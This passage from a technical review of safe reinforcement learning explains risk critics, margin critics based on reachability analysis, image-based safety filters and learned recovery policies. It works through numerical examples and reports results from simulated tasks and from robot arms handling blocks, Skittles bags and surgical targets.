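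The total failure probability can exceed the limit even when the published condition is met. The condition requires the backup's own failure probability at the start to be below the limit, and the per-step allowances to sum to no more than the limit. With a 1% limit, if the first step carries a 0.9% risk that no action can avoid, and the task policy then uses nearly all of a 1% allowance, the total is almost 1.9%. The allowances should instead sum to no more than the limit minus the backup's failure probability at the start.

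RECREG reached its target safety probability in almost all cases when tested on small tasks, such as grid worlds, where tables can hold all the estimates. It fell short mainly in the larger state spaces. For tasks with image input, Goodall and Belardinelli replaced the critic with simulated rollouts of a learned model, so those results provide little evidence about learned critics.

A filter that must work with every task policy cannot avoid some unnecessary interventions. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* with a small example in which the limit is a 50% chance of failure. The agent moves to one of two states with equal probability, and each state offers a safe action and one that leads to failure. A policy that takes the failing action in only one state stays within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails.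 A filter that observes the agent in one state cannot tell what the policy would have done in the other, so to guarantee safety it must block the failing action in at least one state, even for a policy that would have respected the limit. A critic trained on the filtered policy's own behaviour has the missing information, but is valid only for that policy.

*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) adds the remaining risk budget to the state so that the agent can learn how to use it. The critic estimates the lowest discounted cost that any policy could achieve after a given action. When the agent's proposal would exceed the budget on average, the system substitutes the action with the lowest estimate just often enough to bring the average back to the budget. Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, another has zero reward and zero cost, and the limit on the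 average cost is 0.5. If the agent always proposes the first action, the system allows it half the time, whereas a filter that checked each action separately against the limit would always block it. The bound on expected cost holds throughout training, but it loosens as the critic's error grows.

### Pretraining where failures are tolerable

Srinivasan and colleagues aimed to train a critic that predicts the probability of a future violation under the filtered policy. Their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), trains the critic in a setting where failures are tolerable and then uses it on a new task.

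During pretraining, the agent learns an easier or slower version of the task with soft actor-critic, which rewards the policy for randomness as well as for doing the task. The randomness leads the agent into a wide range of states, including unsafe ones. Between rounds of training, the agent runs several episodes with a masked policy, which gives zero probability to every action the critic scores above the threshold and rescales the rest. The critic trains on these episodes, which are kept in a small separate buffer, so it learns mostly from recent, filtered behaviour.

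No program can score every action in a continuous space, so SQRL uses rejection sampling. It draws candidate actions from the policy, scores them and discards those above the threshold. In pretraining, it favours candidates just under the threshold, because their outcomes are the most informative about where the boundary lies. In fine-tuning, it chooses among the remaining candidates according to the policy's probabilities. If none passes, it executes the one with the lowest score. In the experiments, these fallback actions typically steadied the robot but kept it from earning much reward for the rest of the episode. Acceptable actions may exist even when none is drawn. For example, if each independent draw from the policy has a 20% chance of being acceptable, ten candidates will all be unacceptable about 11% of the time.

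In fine-tuning, the agent learns the new task while the mask filters every action. The algorithm also adds the term ν(ε − Q) to the policy's objective, where ε is the threshold and ν is a Lagrange multiplier. It increases ν when the policy's proposed actions score above ε on average and decreases ν when they score below it. The policy thus learns to propose acceptable actions itself, and the mask intervenes less often.

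Unlike in the theory, Srinivasan and colleagues' implementation draws the next action a′ in the critic's target from the unfiltered policy. Early in training the critic predicts that most actions will fail, and they found that filtering with it would reject most of the safe ones. But a target with unfiltered next actions estimates the probability of failure when later actions are not filtered, even if the data come from filtered episodes. The critic in the experiments was therefore closer to the pessimistic kind that the method was meant to avoid.

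### Three simulated tasks

In the first task, an agent moving in two dimensions must reach a goal beyond two lava pits. It can cross a narrow bridge between them or take a longer way around, and noise disturbs its movements. In the second, a four-legged robot learns to walk at 0.3 m/s in pretraining and must then reach 0.4 m/s without falling. In the third, a five-fingered robot hand rotates a cube a quarter turn in pretraining and an additional eighth of a turn in fine-tuning, and dropping the cube counts as a violation.

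On the plane, SQRL fell into the lava in about 1% of cases during fine-tuning. The quadruped fell about 5% of the time, while an agent with the same pretraining but no critic fell about three times as often. SQRL also learned faster and more steadily on the quadruped task, because the agent without a critic lost performance whenever it tried a policy that made it fall. SQRL dropped the cube less than any other method, but the agent without a critic did better at the task, and Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that the critic can be overly cautious. These rates exclude failures during pretraining, which lasted 500,000 steps for the quadruped and a million for the hand.

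They ran the lava task with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.2. The agent consistently went around the pits at 0.05 and straight between them at 0.2, despite the noise. The threshold controls caution both by limiting the probability of failure and by setting how many steps ahead the critic can flag one. With the discount of 0.65 that they list for this task, 0.05 gives six steps' warning of a certain failure and 0.2 gives three. They tuned the threshold and the discount during pretraining because trying out values on the real task would itself be unsafe.

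### What SQRL's guarantee rests on

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy the agent uses in fine-tuning keeps its discounted probability of failure below the threshold, under four assumptions that they make for the analysis and not for the experiments:

- The critic is exactly right about every state and action in its experience.
- The pretraining data cover the states and actions that occur in fine-tuning.
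- An action that can lead directly to a failure does so with a probability above the threshold.
- Every safe state has some action that can lead to another safe state.

The bound depends mostly on accuracy and coverage. If the critic is accurate for the policy that the agent is following, the bound follows almost directly from the definition of the score. Coverage extends this accuracy to the new task, but it is doubtful even in Srinivasan and colleagues' own tests, since a robot walking a third faster will reach states that it rarely encountered before. The critic's errors on such unfamiliar states are a separate problem, which they leave to future work.

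The assumption about large risks matters because the policy changes. The published fine-tuning procedure does not update the pretrained critic, so the critic still predicts failures under the old policy. A new policy could then take a small new risk at every step, as in the backup example that ended at 63%. If every directly dangerous action scores above the threshold, the mask removes them all and these risks cannot build up. This condition has to be slightly stronger than the published one because the score includes the discount. With the default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, an action that has a 12% chance of immediate failure and is otherwise harmless scores 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084, which is below the threshold, so the mask allows it. Under the stronger condition, an accurate critic would prevent every failure as long as the mask left at least one action available. The falls in the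 experiments show that at least one of the assumptions did not hold there.

The last assumption is too weak. The car 10 m from the wall satisfies it even though no action can prevent the crash, because coasting leads to a state 9 m away that is not yet a violation. The method needs an action that scores below the threshold and that the policy has some chance of proposing. The paper's supplement states this requirement after the proof.

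Updating the critic along with the policy keeps its predictions from depending on how an old policy would behave in the future. In a further test on the quadruped, Srinivasan and colleagues found that this raised the task reward considerably during fine-tuning, because the critic became less pessimistic.

### Scoring a whole manoeuvre

It is easier to decide which policy's future the critic should predict if the prediction covers a fixed piece of behaviour. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), the task policy chooses among options, which are short behaviours with their own stopping rule, such as driving to the next intersection. The critic predicts the probability that the whole option will finish safely. Its target is the probability that the current step is safe, multiplied by 1 if the option ends there or by the critic's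 estimate for the next state if it continues. For example, an option with three steps whose safety probabilities are 0.99, 0.95 and 1 has a probability of about 0.94 of finishing safely. The target needs no discount because every option ends within a limited number of steps.

This score does not depend on how the task policy chooses among options, so data from an early, random task policy do not make the critic's scores too low. The filter multiplies the probability of each option by its safety score and rescales the results, so two equally likely options that score 0.9 and 0.1 end up with probabilities of 90% and 10%. Because the filter has no threshold, the agent can still occasionally choose a dangerous option.

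Ascari and colleagues tested the method on simulated city maps where pedestrians block the shortest route in half of the episodes. On the larger map, a pretrained critic brought violations close to zero. A critic that learned alongside the policy cut them by 87% compared with an unfiltered agent choosing among the same options, and by 83% compared with an agent trained under a Lagrangian constraint. These results depend on favourable conditions, because the designers supplied the options and the safety rules, and the sensors had no noise. The critic also predicts violations only until the current option ends, so an option that ends safely at an intersection with no safe exit would get a perfect score.

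### Adapting a critic to changed dynamics

Wear, a weak battery or a dead motor can change which actions are dangerous while the forbidden states stay the same. A critic trained before the change may then be wrong, and training a new one from scratch takes many more failures. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses logs from several environments with different dynamics to prepare the critic to adapt quickly. For each environment, the algorithm takes a gradient step on that environment's data and measures the adjusted critic's error. It then changes the starting parameters to reduce the average error of the adjusted critics. This is meta-learning, which trains a network to perform well after further training.

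The second phase adapts the critic to the new environment using a log 10 to 100 times smaller than the logs from the training environments. In the third phase, the agent learns its task with the adapted critic and a recovery policy, both of which continue to update. The critic's estimates of the probability of a violation start high because the behaviour in the logs often violated the constraints, and they fall as data from the task policy come in.

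Luo and colleagues tested this method on five simulated tasks. In two of them, a running robot had lost power in one joint and had to keep its head or torso off the ground. The method reduced violations by up to a factor of two with similar task performance, and the gain was clearest for these two robots. In two navigation tasks, it did only slightly better than a critic trained on the pooled logs. Luo and colleagues suggest that the safe behaviours in those tasks barely changed with the dynamics, so there was little to adapt to.

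They also tested one of the robots with joints weakened to 50 to 95% of their power, although the training logs contained only complete failures. The method still had fewer violations than the pooled critic and performed the task better. The amount of data from the new environment mattered more. Performance changed little when they cut this adaptation log from 40,000 steps to 10,000, but it fell with 5,000 or fewer. The full 40,000 steps came from random actions on the damaged robot and included about 2,400 violations, which would be a lot for a real machine.

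## Training a critic on the distance to failure, and from images

A risk critic trains on the same label, zero, whether a car stops half a metre from a wall or fifty metres away. If a sensor can measure the distance, a critic can train on that instead. This critic predicts how close the system will come to failure if it does everything it can to stay safe.

### The worst margin under the best behaviour

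The margin l(s) is a number that is negative in forbidden states and positive elsewhere. For the car it is the distance to the wall, and it can go negative if we picture the wall as a line on the road that the car can cross. The critic's value V(s) is the lowest margin that will ever occur, provided the agent acts to keep that lowest margin as high as possible. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the equation it satisfies:

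V(s) = min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Here s′ is the state that action a leads to. The maximum is over actions, so it gives the value of the safest one, and the minimum gives the smallest distance to failure along the way.

The car 10 m from the wall at 10 m/s has a margin of +10. Full braking would stop it 2.5 m past the line, and no other action does better, so its value is −2.5. States with a negative value are the ones Hans and colleagues called supercritical. From 18 m at the same speed, coasting for half a second leads to a state with a value of +0.5, while accelerating leads to one with a value of about −2.4. A filter that requires a positive value after the next step therefore allows only coasting.

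The safety function of Hans and colleagues also took a minimum over time, but under a backup policy that someone had to supply. Here the maximum over actions also provides the backup policy, which in each state takes the action that leads to the highest V.

Control engineers call this kind of calculation Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis, and they traditionally solve it on a grid of states. A grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six. Reinforcement learning can approximate V for larger systems, but only with a modified equation.

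### Why the equation needs a discount

The equation above can have more than one solution. For a car parked 10 m from the wall with its engine off, it reads V = min{10, V}, which holds for 10 and for every smaller number. If a network starts with an estimate of −3, no update will ever correct it. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor:

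V(s) = (1 − γ) · l(s) + γ · min{ l(s), max over a of V(s′) }

With γ = 0.9, the first update for the parked car raises −3 to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−3) = −1.7, and each later update closes another tenth of the remaining gap to 10. More generally, one update shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most γ times its previous size. An update with this property is called a contraction. It leaves exactly one set of estimates unchanged, and repeated updates approach that set from any starting point.

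Discounting can also make a state look safer than it is, but never less safe, because it mixes in the current margin, which is never lower than the worst future one. Suppose the car at 10 m acts every half second. Under full braking its margins are 10, 5.5, 2, −0.5, −2 and −2.5. With γ = 0.9 the discounted value is about +0.01, so the critic would rate a car that is certain to crash as barely safe. With γ = 0.9999, which Nakamura and colleagues used, the value is −2.50. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, start training at γ = 0.85, where estimates settle quickly, and raise it to 0.9999. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) criticizes discounted versions that alter the meaning of the value, and proposes one that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe states.

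### Risk critics and margin critics compared

A margin critic needs a number in every state, whereas a risk critic needs only yes-or-no labels. A designer can easily supply that number for a distance or a temperature, but not for a spilled drink.

The margin critic's threshold has a direct physical meaning, unlike a threshold on a discounted risk score. Zero separates the states where the system can still avoid failure from those where it cannot, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps half a metre in reserve. The margin threshold still needs some tuning, because engineers usually set it above zero to allow for errors in the critic and delays in the machine.

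The two kinds of critic also differ in the future actions they assume. SQRL's risk critic predicts what happens if the task policy keeps acting. The margin critic predicts what happens if the safest available actions are taken from the next step on, whatever the task policy would have done, so one critic can be used with many task policies. This assumption is harmless in a deterministic system, because every state with a positive value has an action that leads to another such state. The filter can therefore accept a proposed action now and still override a later one.

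Randomness is harder for a margin critic to handle. Suppose an action leads to a state worth +2 nine times in ten and to a state worth −3 otherwise. A critic that averages over next states gives the action +1.5 and so accepts it, despite a 10% chance of reaching a state where failure is certain. An accurate, undiscounted risk critic would give the action a score of at least 0.1. The designer can instead train the margin critic on the worst outcome, which gives −3, but the critic then rejects the action even if the bad outcome is one in a million. The discounted equation in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two approaches by using the worst case for a disturbance, such as wind, and averaging over the remaining randomness.

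The main advantage of training a margin critic is that every step provides useful information. When a car brakes hard and stops half a metre short of an obstacle, the risk critic's training labels are all zeros. The margin critic's labels are the shrinking distances to the obstacle, from which it can learn that the car had only half a metre to spare when it began to brake. Unless the data include some crashes, the margin critic still has to extrapolate to states where it is too late to brake.

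### Monitor, fallback and intervention

Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, review the main families of filter and point out that seemingly unrelated designs share a modular structure. The parts are usually called the monitor, which checks whether a proposed action is safe; the fallback policy, which can keep the system safe by itself; and the intervention rule, which determines how the two combine with the task policy. In the Simplex architecture, the monitor checks whether the plant is still inside the recovery region, the fallback is the simple controller, and the intervention is a complete switch. A linearized safety layer has a monitor and an intervention rule, which applies the smallest correction, but no separate fallback. Training a margin critic produces both a monitor and a fallback but does not specify the intervention rule.

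### Learning the margin from camera images

Some failures, such as spilling a bag of sweets, are easy to recognise in a photograph, but the distance to them is hard to specify. Nakamura and colleagues built a margin critic for such failures.

Training starts with a world model. Its encoder compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. Both learn from logged images and actions. A classifier is then trained to score the latent state above a positive threshold for images that a person has labelled safe, and below the negative of that threshold for images of failures. This score replaces l(s).

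Finally, the critic and its fallback policy learn from imagined rollouts. Each rollout begins with a real image from the log, and the world model predicts everything that follows, so the robot doesn't have to move when the fallback policy tries actions that would empty the bag. However, the world model can predict spills only if its log contains some, so failures must still happen during data collection. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, also warn that errors in the world model can make the critic overconfident.

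Nakamura and colleagues first checked the method on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and steers around a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly on a grid. The image-based critic rated 2.4% of states wrongly, compared with 1.9% for a critic given the car's true position and heading. They then started the car from 250 states in which the exact solution could avoid the obstacle. The image-based fallback policy avoided it from 240 of these states, and the fallback policy given the true state avoided it from 246.

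### Toppled blocks and spilled Skittles

In the second simulated task, a robot arm must lift a green block from between two red ones. It may touch, push and tilt the red blocks but must not knock them over, so a rule against collisions would be useless. In one failed attempt, the classifier gave no warning until step 28, after the red blocks had fallen. The critic's value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

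Nakamura and colleagues also used this task to compare the two kinds of critic directly. They trained a risk critic with SQRL's loss, using the same world model and failure classifier. Unlike the original SQRL critic, it estimated risk on the assumption that the lowest-risk actions would follow, so both critics estimated the outcome of the best attempt to avoid failure. Each filter then supervised 50 runs of the same task policy, which had been trained with a penalty for toppling blocks.

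| Filter | Lifted the green block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Margin critic | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The arm toppled a block in ten runs with the margin critic and in eleven with the stricter risk critic, so the two were about equally safe. They differed in how much they obstructed the task. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the risk critic is extremely sensitive to its threshold. They report the margin critic at only one threshold, 0.4 on a scale from −1 to 1, so its sensitivity to the threshold is unknown.

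For the hardware test, a Franka Research 3 arm with two cameras handled an open bag of Skittles. The log held 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random actions, 150 of grasps without a spill and 150 of grasps with one. The lead author labelled them in about two and a half hours by marking the frame where failure began in each trajectory. The filter ran 15 times a second. When a remote operator tried to yank the bag up by its closed end, the filter blocked the movement. When the operator moved the bag from side to side, the filter only slowed the movement, and it did not interfere when they lifted the bag by its open end.

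The same filter then supervised a policy that lifted real bags by the wrong end because it had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag. Alone, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 runs, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled some in 4 of 15, and in three of those it lost only one Skittle. A better policy lost one Skittle in 15 runs with or without the filter, which suggests that the filter does not interfere with good behaviour. These counts include only runs in which the arm had grasped the bag. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which are stiffer.

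### What a yes-or-no classifier does to the margin

Training a critic on a classifier's score instead of a measured distance loses much of the dense signal that made margin critics useful. The score is close to its maximum for almost every safe image and drops abruptly at the edge of failure. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that the critic then gives similarly high values to nearly all actions until just before failure. The critic can still trigger a switch to the fallback policy, but it is a poor guide to which of several actions is safer.

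Their remedy leaves the labels unchanged and adds a training penalty that keeps the classifier's slope moderate along straight lines between safe and failed examples. In a simulated car task, this cut the largest one-step jump in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 with no loss of accuracy.

A smoother critic makes it possible to use a control barrier function, a gentler intervention rule that limits how fast the value may fall. If the value is 0.4 and each step must preserve at least 85% of it, the executed action must score at least 0.34. The filter samples thousands of candidate actions and executes the acceptable one closest to the proposal. This requires accurate scores for the actions the task policy is likely to propose, which are rare in data from the fallback policy alone. Half of the training rollouts therefore come from the task policy, which makes the critic less independent of that policy.

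They tested the filters on the bag of Skittles, with 60 trials each. The unfiltered policy spilled in 62% of trials and lifted the bag safely in 38%. A filter that switched completely to the fallback policy prevented every spill, but the arm stalled instead, and the success rate stayed at 38%. The gradual rule also prevented every spill, and it raised the success rate to 80% with the smoothed margin but left it at 38% without the smoothing.

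### Changing the constraint at run time

Each of these critics learns a fixed set of forbidden states, so a new constraint means training a new critic. Agrawal and colleagues instead give the critic an image of the outcome to avoid as an additional input. The margin is the negative of the similarity between the current latent state and the image's latent state. Each training rollout uses a random image from the log as the forbidden outcome, so the trained critic can be used to avoid whatever outcome its input image shows.

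Raw latent states were a poor basis for measuring similarity, because two images can look alike in ways that are irrelevant to the failure. Agrawal and colleagues therefore train a small extra network to measure relevant similarities, such as how near the car is to the place in the picture. In a simulated car task, this network reduced the share of unsafe states that the critic rated as safe from 48% to about 8%.

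A filter trained with a classifier for one fixed obstacle missed only 4%, but a fixed filter that used similarity also missed 8%, so most of the difference seems to come from the similarity measure. Letting the constraint vary therefore barely reduced accuracy. Of the starting states from which the car could stay safe, the fallback policy kept it safe in 92%, compared with 91% for the fixed filter with a classifier.

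The user also has to decide what degree of similarity counts as failure. Agrawal and colleagues collect pairs of images that count as the same failure and set the threshold so that it catches a chosen share of them, for example 90%. This procedure, called conformal calibration, guarantees that the threshold will catch that share of new pairs of the same kind, but the guarantee doesn't cover the critic's predictions. The user can change the threshold without retraining the critic. Subtracting a constant from every margin lowers every value by the same constant, so applying a stricter threshold to the trained critic has the same effect as training a new one with a larger forbidden region.

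In a hardware test, a Franka arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush, and a picture showed where the chocolates must not go. In 30 replayed sweeps aimed close to the forbidden regions, the chocolates came closer than allowed less than 2% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues also trained three fixed filters for three regions of the table. When the picture showed a place between two of those regions, only the adaptable filter detected the danger. The adaptable filter can only adapt to pictures like those in the world model's log, and its similarity network needed the positions of the objects in 300 labelled trajectories.

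## Switching to a learned recovery policy

Training a margin critic also produces a fallback policy. A risk critic only scores actions, so the system needs another way to choose a replacement when the critic rejects an action. SQRL looks for one among the task policy's other candidates. This helps little if the task policy has never learned the manoeuvre needed, such as backing away from a leaning stack of blocks. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) instead trains a second policy purely to reduce risk.

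### Recovery RL step by step

The designer first collects a log of transitions that includes violations. The log need not show how to do the task, so simple scripts can produce it. For navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the agent at random positions and drove it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper must lift one block from among several, they steered the gripper toward the target block and added noise to its final movements, making it likely to knock a block over.

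The algorithm trains a risk critic and a recovery policy on this log. Once the agent starts on the task, every step follows the same routine:

1. The task policy proposes an action, and the critic scores it.
2. If the score is at or below the risk threshold, the agent executes the proposed action. Otherwise, it executes the recovery policy's action.
3. The algorithm records the result and updates the task policy, the recovery policy and the critic. The task policy's copy of the record lists the action it proposed, even if the recovery policy acted.

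The state-action pairs that score above the threshold form the recovery set. For the car 18 m from the wall at 10 m/s, an accurate critic would put accelerating in this set but not coasting. Thananjeyan and colleagues mention a simpler variant that scores only states, but it can't switch to the recovery policy until the agent has reached a dangerous state, which is too late for the car.

### Why two policies

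Most of the earlier methods train one policy on a joint objective, such as the return minus λ times the predicted risk, so a large enough reward can outweigh any risk. With λ = 100, the policy would take a 30% chance of failure for an extra reward of 40, because the penalty is only 30. It would not take an 8% chance of failure for an extra reward of 2. A risk threshold of 0.1 would block the first action and allow the second, because it ignores the reward.

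Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that the conflict between exploring for the task and avoiding violations can also lead a single policy to a poor solution. With two policies, each has one objective, and designers can use a standard algorithm for both. The recovery policy can also learn before the agent tries the task. On the block task, three methods with a penalty weight were fairly sensitive to its value. Recovery RL kept violations relatively low over a range of thresholds, as long as the critic's discount factor stayed the same.

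### Two ways to build the recovery policy

The model-free recovery policy is a network that maps each state to one action. Training computes the gradient of the critic's score with respect to that action and adjusts the network to lower the score. The unrolling safety layer uses the same gradient to adjust actions while the agent is running, whereas the recovery network learns during training to output actions with low scores.

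The model-based version learns to predict the next state and then plans. In tasks without images, it draws 400 candidate sequences of 5 to 15 actions, predicts the states each would lead to, and adds up the critic's scores along each sequence. It keeps the 40 sequences with the lowest totals, searches again near those, and repeats this for five rounds. The agent executes the first action of the resulting plan, then plans again at the next step. For image tasks, the model predicts latent states.

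Planning may be less affected by a wrong score than a network that minimizes the immediate score. Suppose the critic mistakenly gives action A a score of 0.1, although it leads to states where the next two scores are 0.5 and 0.6. Action B scores 0.2, followed by 0.1 and 0.05. The network would choose A. If a planner predicted the next states correctly, it would total 1.2 for A and 0.35 for B, and choose B.

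### Six simulated tasks and a surgical robot

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method with ten random seeds on six simulated tasks. In three, the agent steered a point around obstacles or through a maze, and in a fourth it navigated a maze using only images. The other two were the block task, in which tilting any block by 15° counted as a violation, and a harder version with another arm moving through the workspace.

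The Recovery RL paper compares its method with an unconstrained agent and five safe methods, including SQRL, a Lagrangian method and a fixed penalty for violations. All the safe methods except the fixed penalty used a critic pretrained on the same logged data, so the comparison mainly tests how the methods use their critics. The score was successes divided by violations, with 1 added to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's score was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method.

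On the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a surgical robot, the agent used overhead camera images to bring the tip of an instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching printed obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method, but each method was run only three times, and Recovery RL was compared only with the unconstrained agent and the Lagrangian method.

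Both versions of the recovery policy did well on the navigation tasks. On the two block tasks, the model-free version did much worse than the planner, which Thananjeyan and colleagues attribute to the planner's tolerance of critic errors. The timing of the switch may also have contributed. In the plain block task, the model-free version used a discount factor of 0.75 and a threshold of 0.25, so its critic could flag an inevitable failure up to four steps ahead. The planner used 0.85 and 0.35, which allowed up to six steps of warning. SQRL and the Lagrangian method used the same settings as the model-free version.

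### Limits of the success-to-violation ratio

Very different safety records can produce the same ratio. An agent with 999 successes and 99 violations scores 1,000/100 = 10, and so does an agent with nine successes and no violations. If violations destroy equipment, the second agent may be far preferable. Episodes in which the agent merely stalls do not affect the ratio. In the separate counts, Recovery RL generally had few violations and a comparable or greater number of successes, except in the block task with the moving arm, where it succeeded less often than the best alternative.

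The ratio also leaves out the violations in the pretraining log, which made up 363 of 20,000 transitions in the plain block task and 649 of 6,000 on the surgical robot. Leaving them out does not bias the comparison between methods that used the same log, but it understates the total damage from learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues also tuned each method to maximize the ratio, and the counts exclude violations during those tuning runs.

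The measured benefit of a recovery policy can depend considerably on whether pretraining is counted. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) reports results both ways for three simulated walking robots. Its method hands control to a pretrained recovery policy whenever the robot leaves a region of height and tilt that the designer has marked as safe. The baseline was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, with no recovery policy. Compared with this baseline, the method reduced falls during training by factors of about 255, 43 and 21 when pretraining was not counted, and by factors of 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8 when it was. Reusing the recovery policy would spread the pretraining over more training runs.

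### Pretraining and the size of the log

In the plain block task, Thananjeyan and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. Performance fell sharply when they skipped pretraining of the critic and the recovery policy, but much less when they kept pretraining and stopped updating both during the task. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the two components learned in pretraining.

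Recovery RL still performed well when the log was cut from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, and deteriorated significantly only below that. If the smaller log had the same proportion of violations, it contained about 18 violating transitions. This is encouraging for physical robots, but the result comes from a single simulated task, with a log that deliberately concentrated on the approach to the blocks.

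### Detection and rescue

A violation can occur because the critic missed the danger or because the recovery policy could not avert it. Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded which policy was in control at each violation. The table shows the share of violations that happened when the recovery policy was already active.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
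| Maze seen through images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | Not tested |

They conclude that in most tasks the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred. This holds for the two mazes and the plain block task. On the surgical robot, every violation happened while the task policy was in control, so a better recovery policy could not have prevented any of them. Violations in the two simplest navigation tasks were too rare to show a pattern.

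Even where the share is high, the critic may have detected the danger too late. If it triggers the switch when the car is 10 m from the wall, the recovery policy can brake fully and still crash. The count attributes that crash to the recovery policy, as Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge. In the first maze, the discount factor was 0.5 and the threshold 0.15, so the critic could flag a collision at most two steps ahead, even if the collision was certain. To tell whether the switch came too late or the recovery policy acted poorly, a designer could restart the simulator from the moment of the switch and search for actions that would have avoided the violation.

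A high share also does not mean that rescues usually fail. If the critic raises 1,000 alarms and the recovery policy averts 990 violations, the ten violations that still occur give a share of 100%. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that where recovery is hard to learn, the agent could use the alarm to call a human supervisor. That would work only if the alarm left the person enough time to act, and on the surgical robot no alarm would have come before the violations.

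### Conditions for a successful switch

According to Thananjeyan and colleagues, the mechanism keeps the agent out of danger if the critic is correct and the recovery policy's actions lower the critic's risk score. The switch must also happen while some available action can still help. A correct critic accounts for this in principle, but may leave very little margin. Recovery RL's critic learns from the actions actually executed, including those of the recovery policy, so its predictions assume that the recovery policy will intervene later. It would therefore rate coasting at 18 m as safe, even though any later delay or error that uses up more than half a metre would cause a crash.

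An error in the critic can also make both detection and recovery fail. If the critic underestimates the risk of a dangerous region, the system will let the task policy enter it, and the recovery policy may steer toward it.

Even when the critic is correct, a lower score does not always mean a lower risk, because discounting gives later failures less weight. With a discount factor of 0.85, a recovery policy that minimizes the score would choose certain failure in ten steps (a score of about 0.20) over a 25% chance of failure on the next step with no danger afterwards (about 0.21). Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by training their backup policy with the same penalty for every failure, however late it occurs. They also note that Recovery RL lacks explicit safety guarantees.

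### Learning to recover before the task begins

Later methods often finish training the recovery policy before the task starts. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yuan and Ren, 2023) trains a critic on random behaviour, then uses the negative of the critic's score as the reward for the recovery policy. Neither the critic nor the recovery policy depends on the task. However, the recovery policy and a later task policy can push the agent back and forth at the edge of the recovery set.

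A recovery policy can also be trained from a policy that has learned a related skill. *Race to Recovery* (2026) takes a policy that has learned to race a car and trains it for another 50 million steps to recover quickly from as many starting states as possible. The training keeps the policy's car control but discards its old value estimates, which predicted racing rewards. It also makes the policy's actions more random at first, so that the policy explores new behaviour instead of repeating its racing behaviour.

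Demonstrations can teach a robot arm how to recover. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) train a recovery policy to imitate demonstrated escapes from near-failures, then improve it on the recorded data. A world model, trained on successful and failed attempts, predicts whether the task policy would cause a failure within the next few steps. The recovery policy and world model stay fixed while the task policy learns, but the predictions still reflect changes in the task policy because the world model simulates that policy's current actions.

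In a test on a Franka arm, this method reduced failures by an average of 73.1% over three tasks, including pushing a fragile object around a wall, compared with the same kind of learner without any safety mechanism. Each learner trained for 50 episodes per task. The method's return rose by an average of 11.3% during training, and ended higher than the other learner's on two tasks and slightly lower on the fragile-object task. A person needed 30 to 60 minutes per task to demonstrate successes, failures and recoveries by remote control. In four simulated tasks, the method reduced failures by an average of 43.6%, but the simulated arm still pushed the fragile object into the wall in about 3,400 episodes over a million training steps.

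Li and colleagues also argue that replacing risky actions can improve task performance. Their proof assumes that safe actions are better for the task on average than risky ones. This assumption is plausible when a failure also spoils the task, but less plausible when a risky shortcut usually works.

### Changing one component at a time

Li and colleagues tested the critic and the recovery policy separately in their simulated tasks. Failures rose by between 14% and 92% when they replaced the world model with the type of critic used in Recovery RL, and by between 11% and 130% when they kept the world model but replaced the recovery policy with a planner. Both of the largest increases were in a task where the arm hits a ball that must stay within a boundary. In a task with a vase in the way, the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

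The planner did poorly in Li and colleagues' experiments, but on Recovery RL's block tasks, planning worked better than a learned policy. These results do not establish that either approach is better in general, because the planners had different objectives and the learned policies were trained differently. Recovery RL's planner minimized risk, whereas Li and colleagues' planner looked for the highest return among the sequences it predicted to be safe. Li and colleagues' learned policy had 120 demonstrated recoveries per task to imitate, while Recovery RL's had only the critic's scores.

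*SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) kept the recovery policy the same and changed only the critic and the switching rule. The recovery policy learned from 150 to 200 trajectories in which a person steered the robot away from near-failures. In the main experiment, a Franka arm learned to plug in a USB connector without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas of a motherboard. Each method had three training sessions of three hours.

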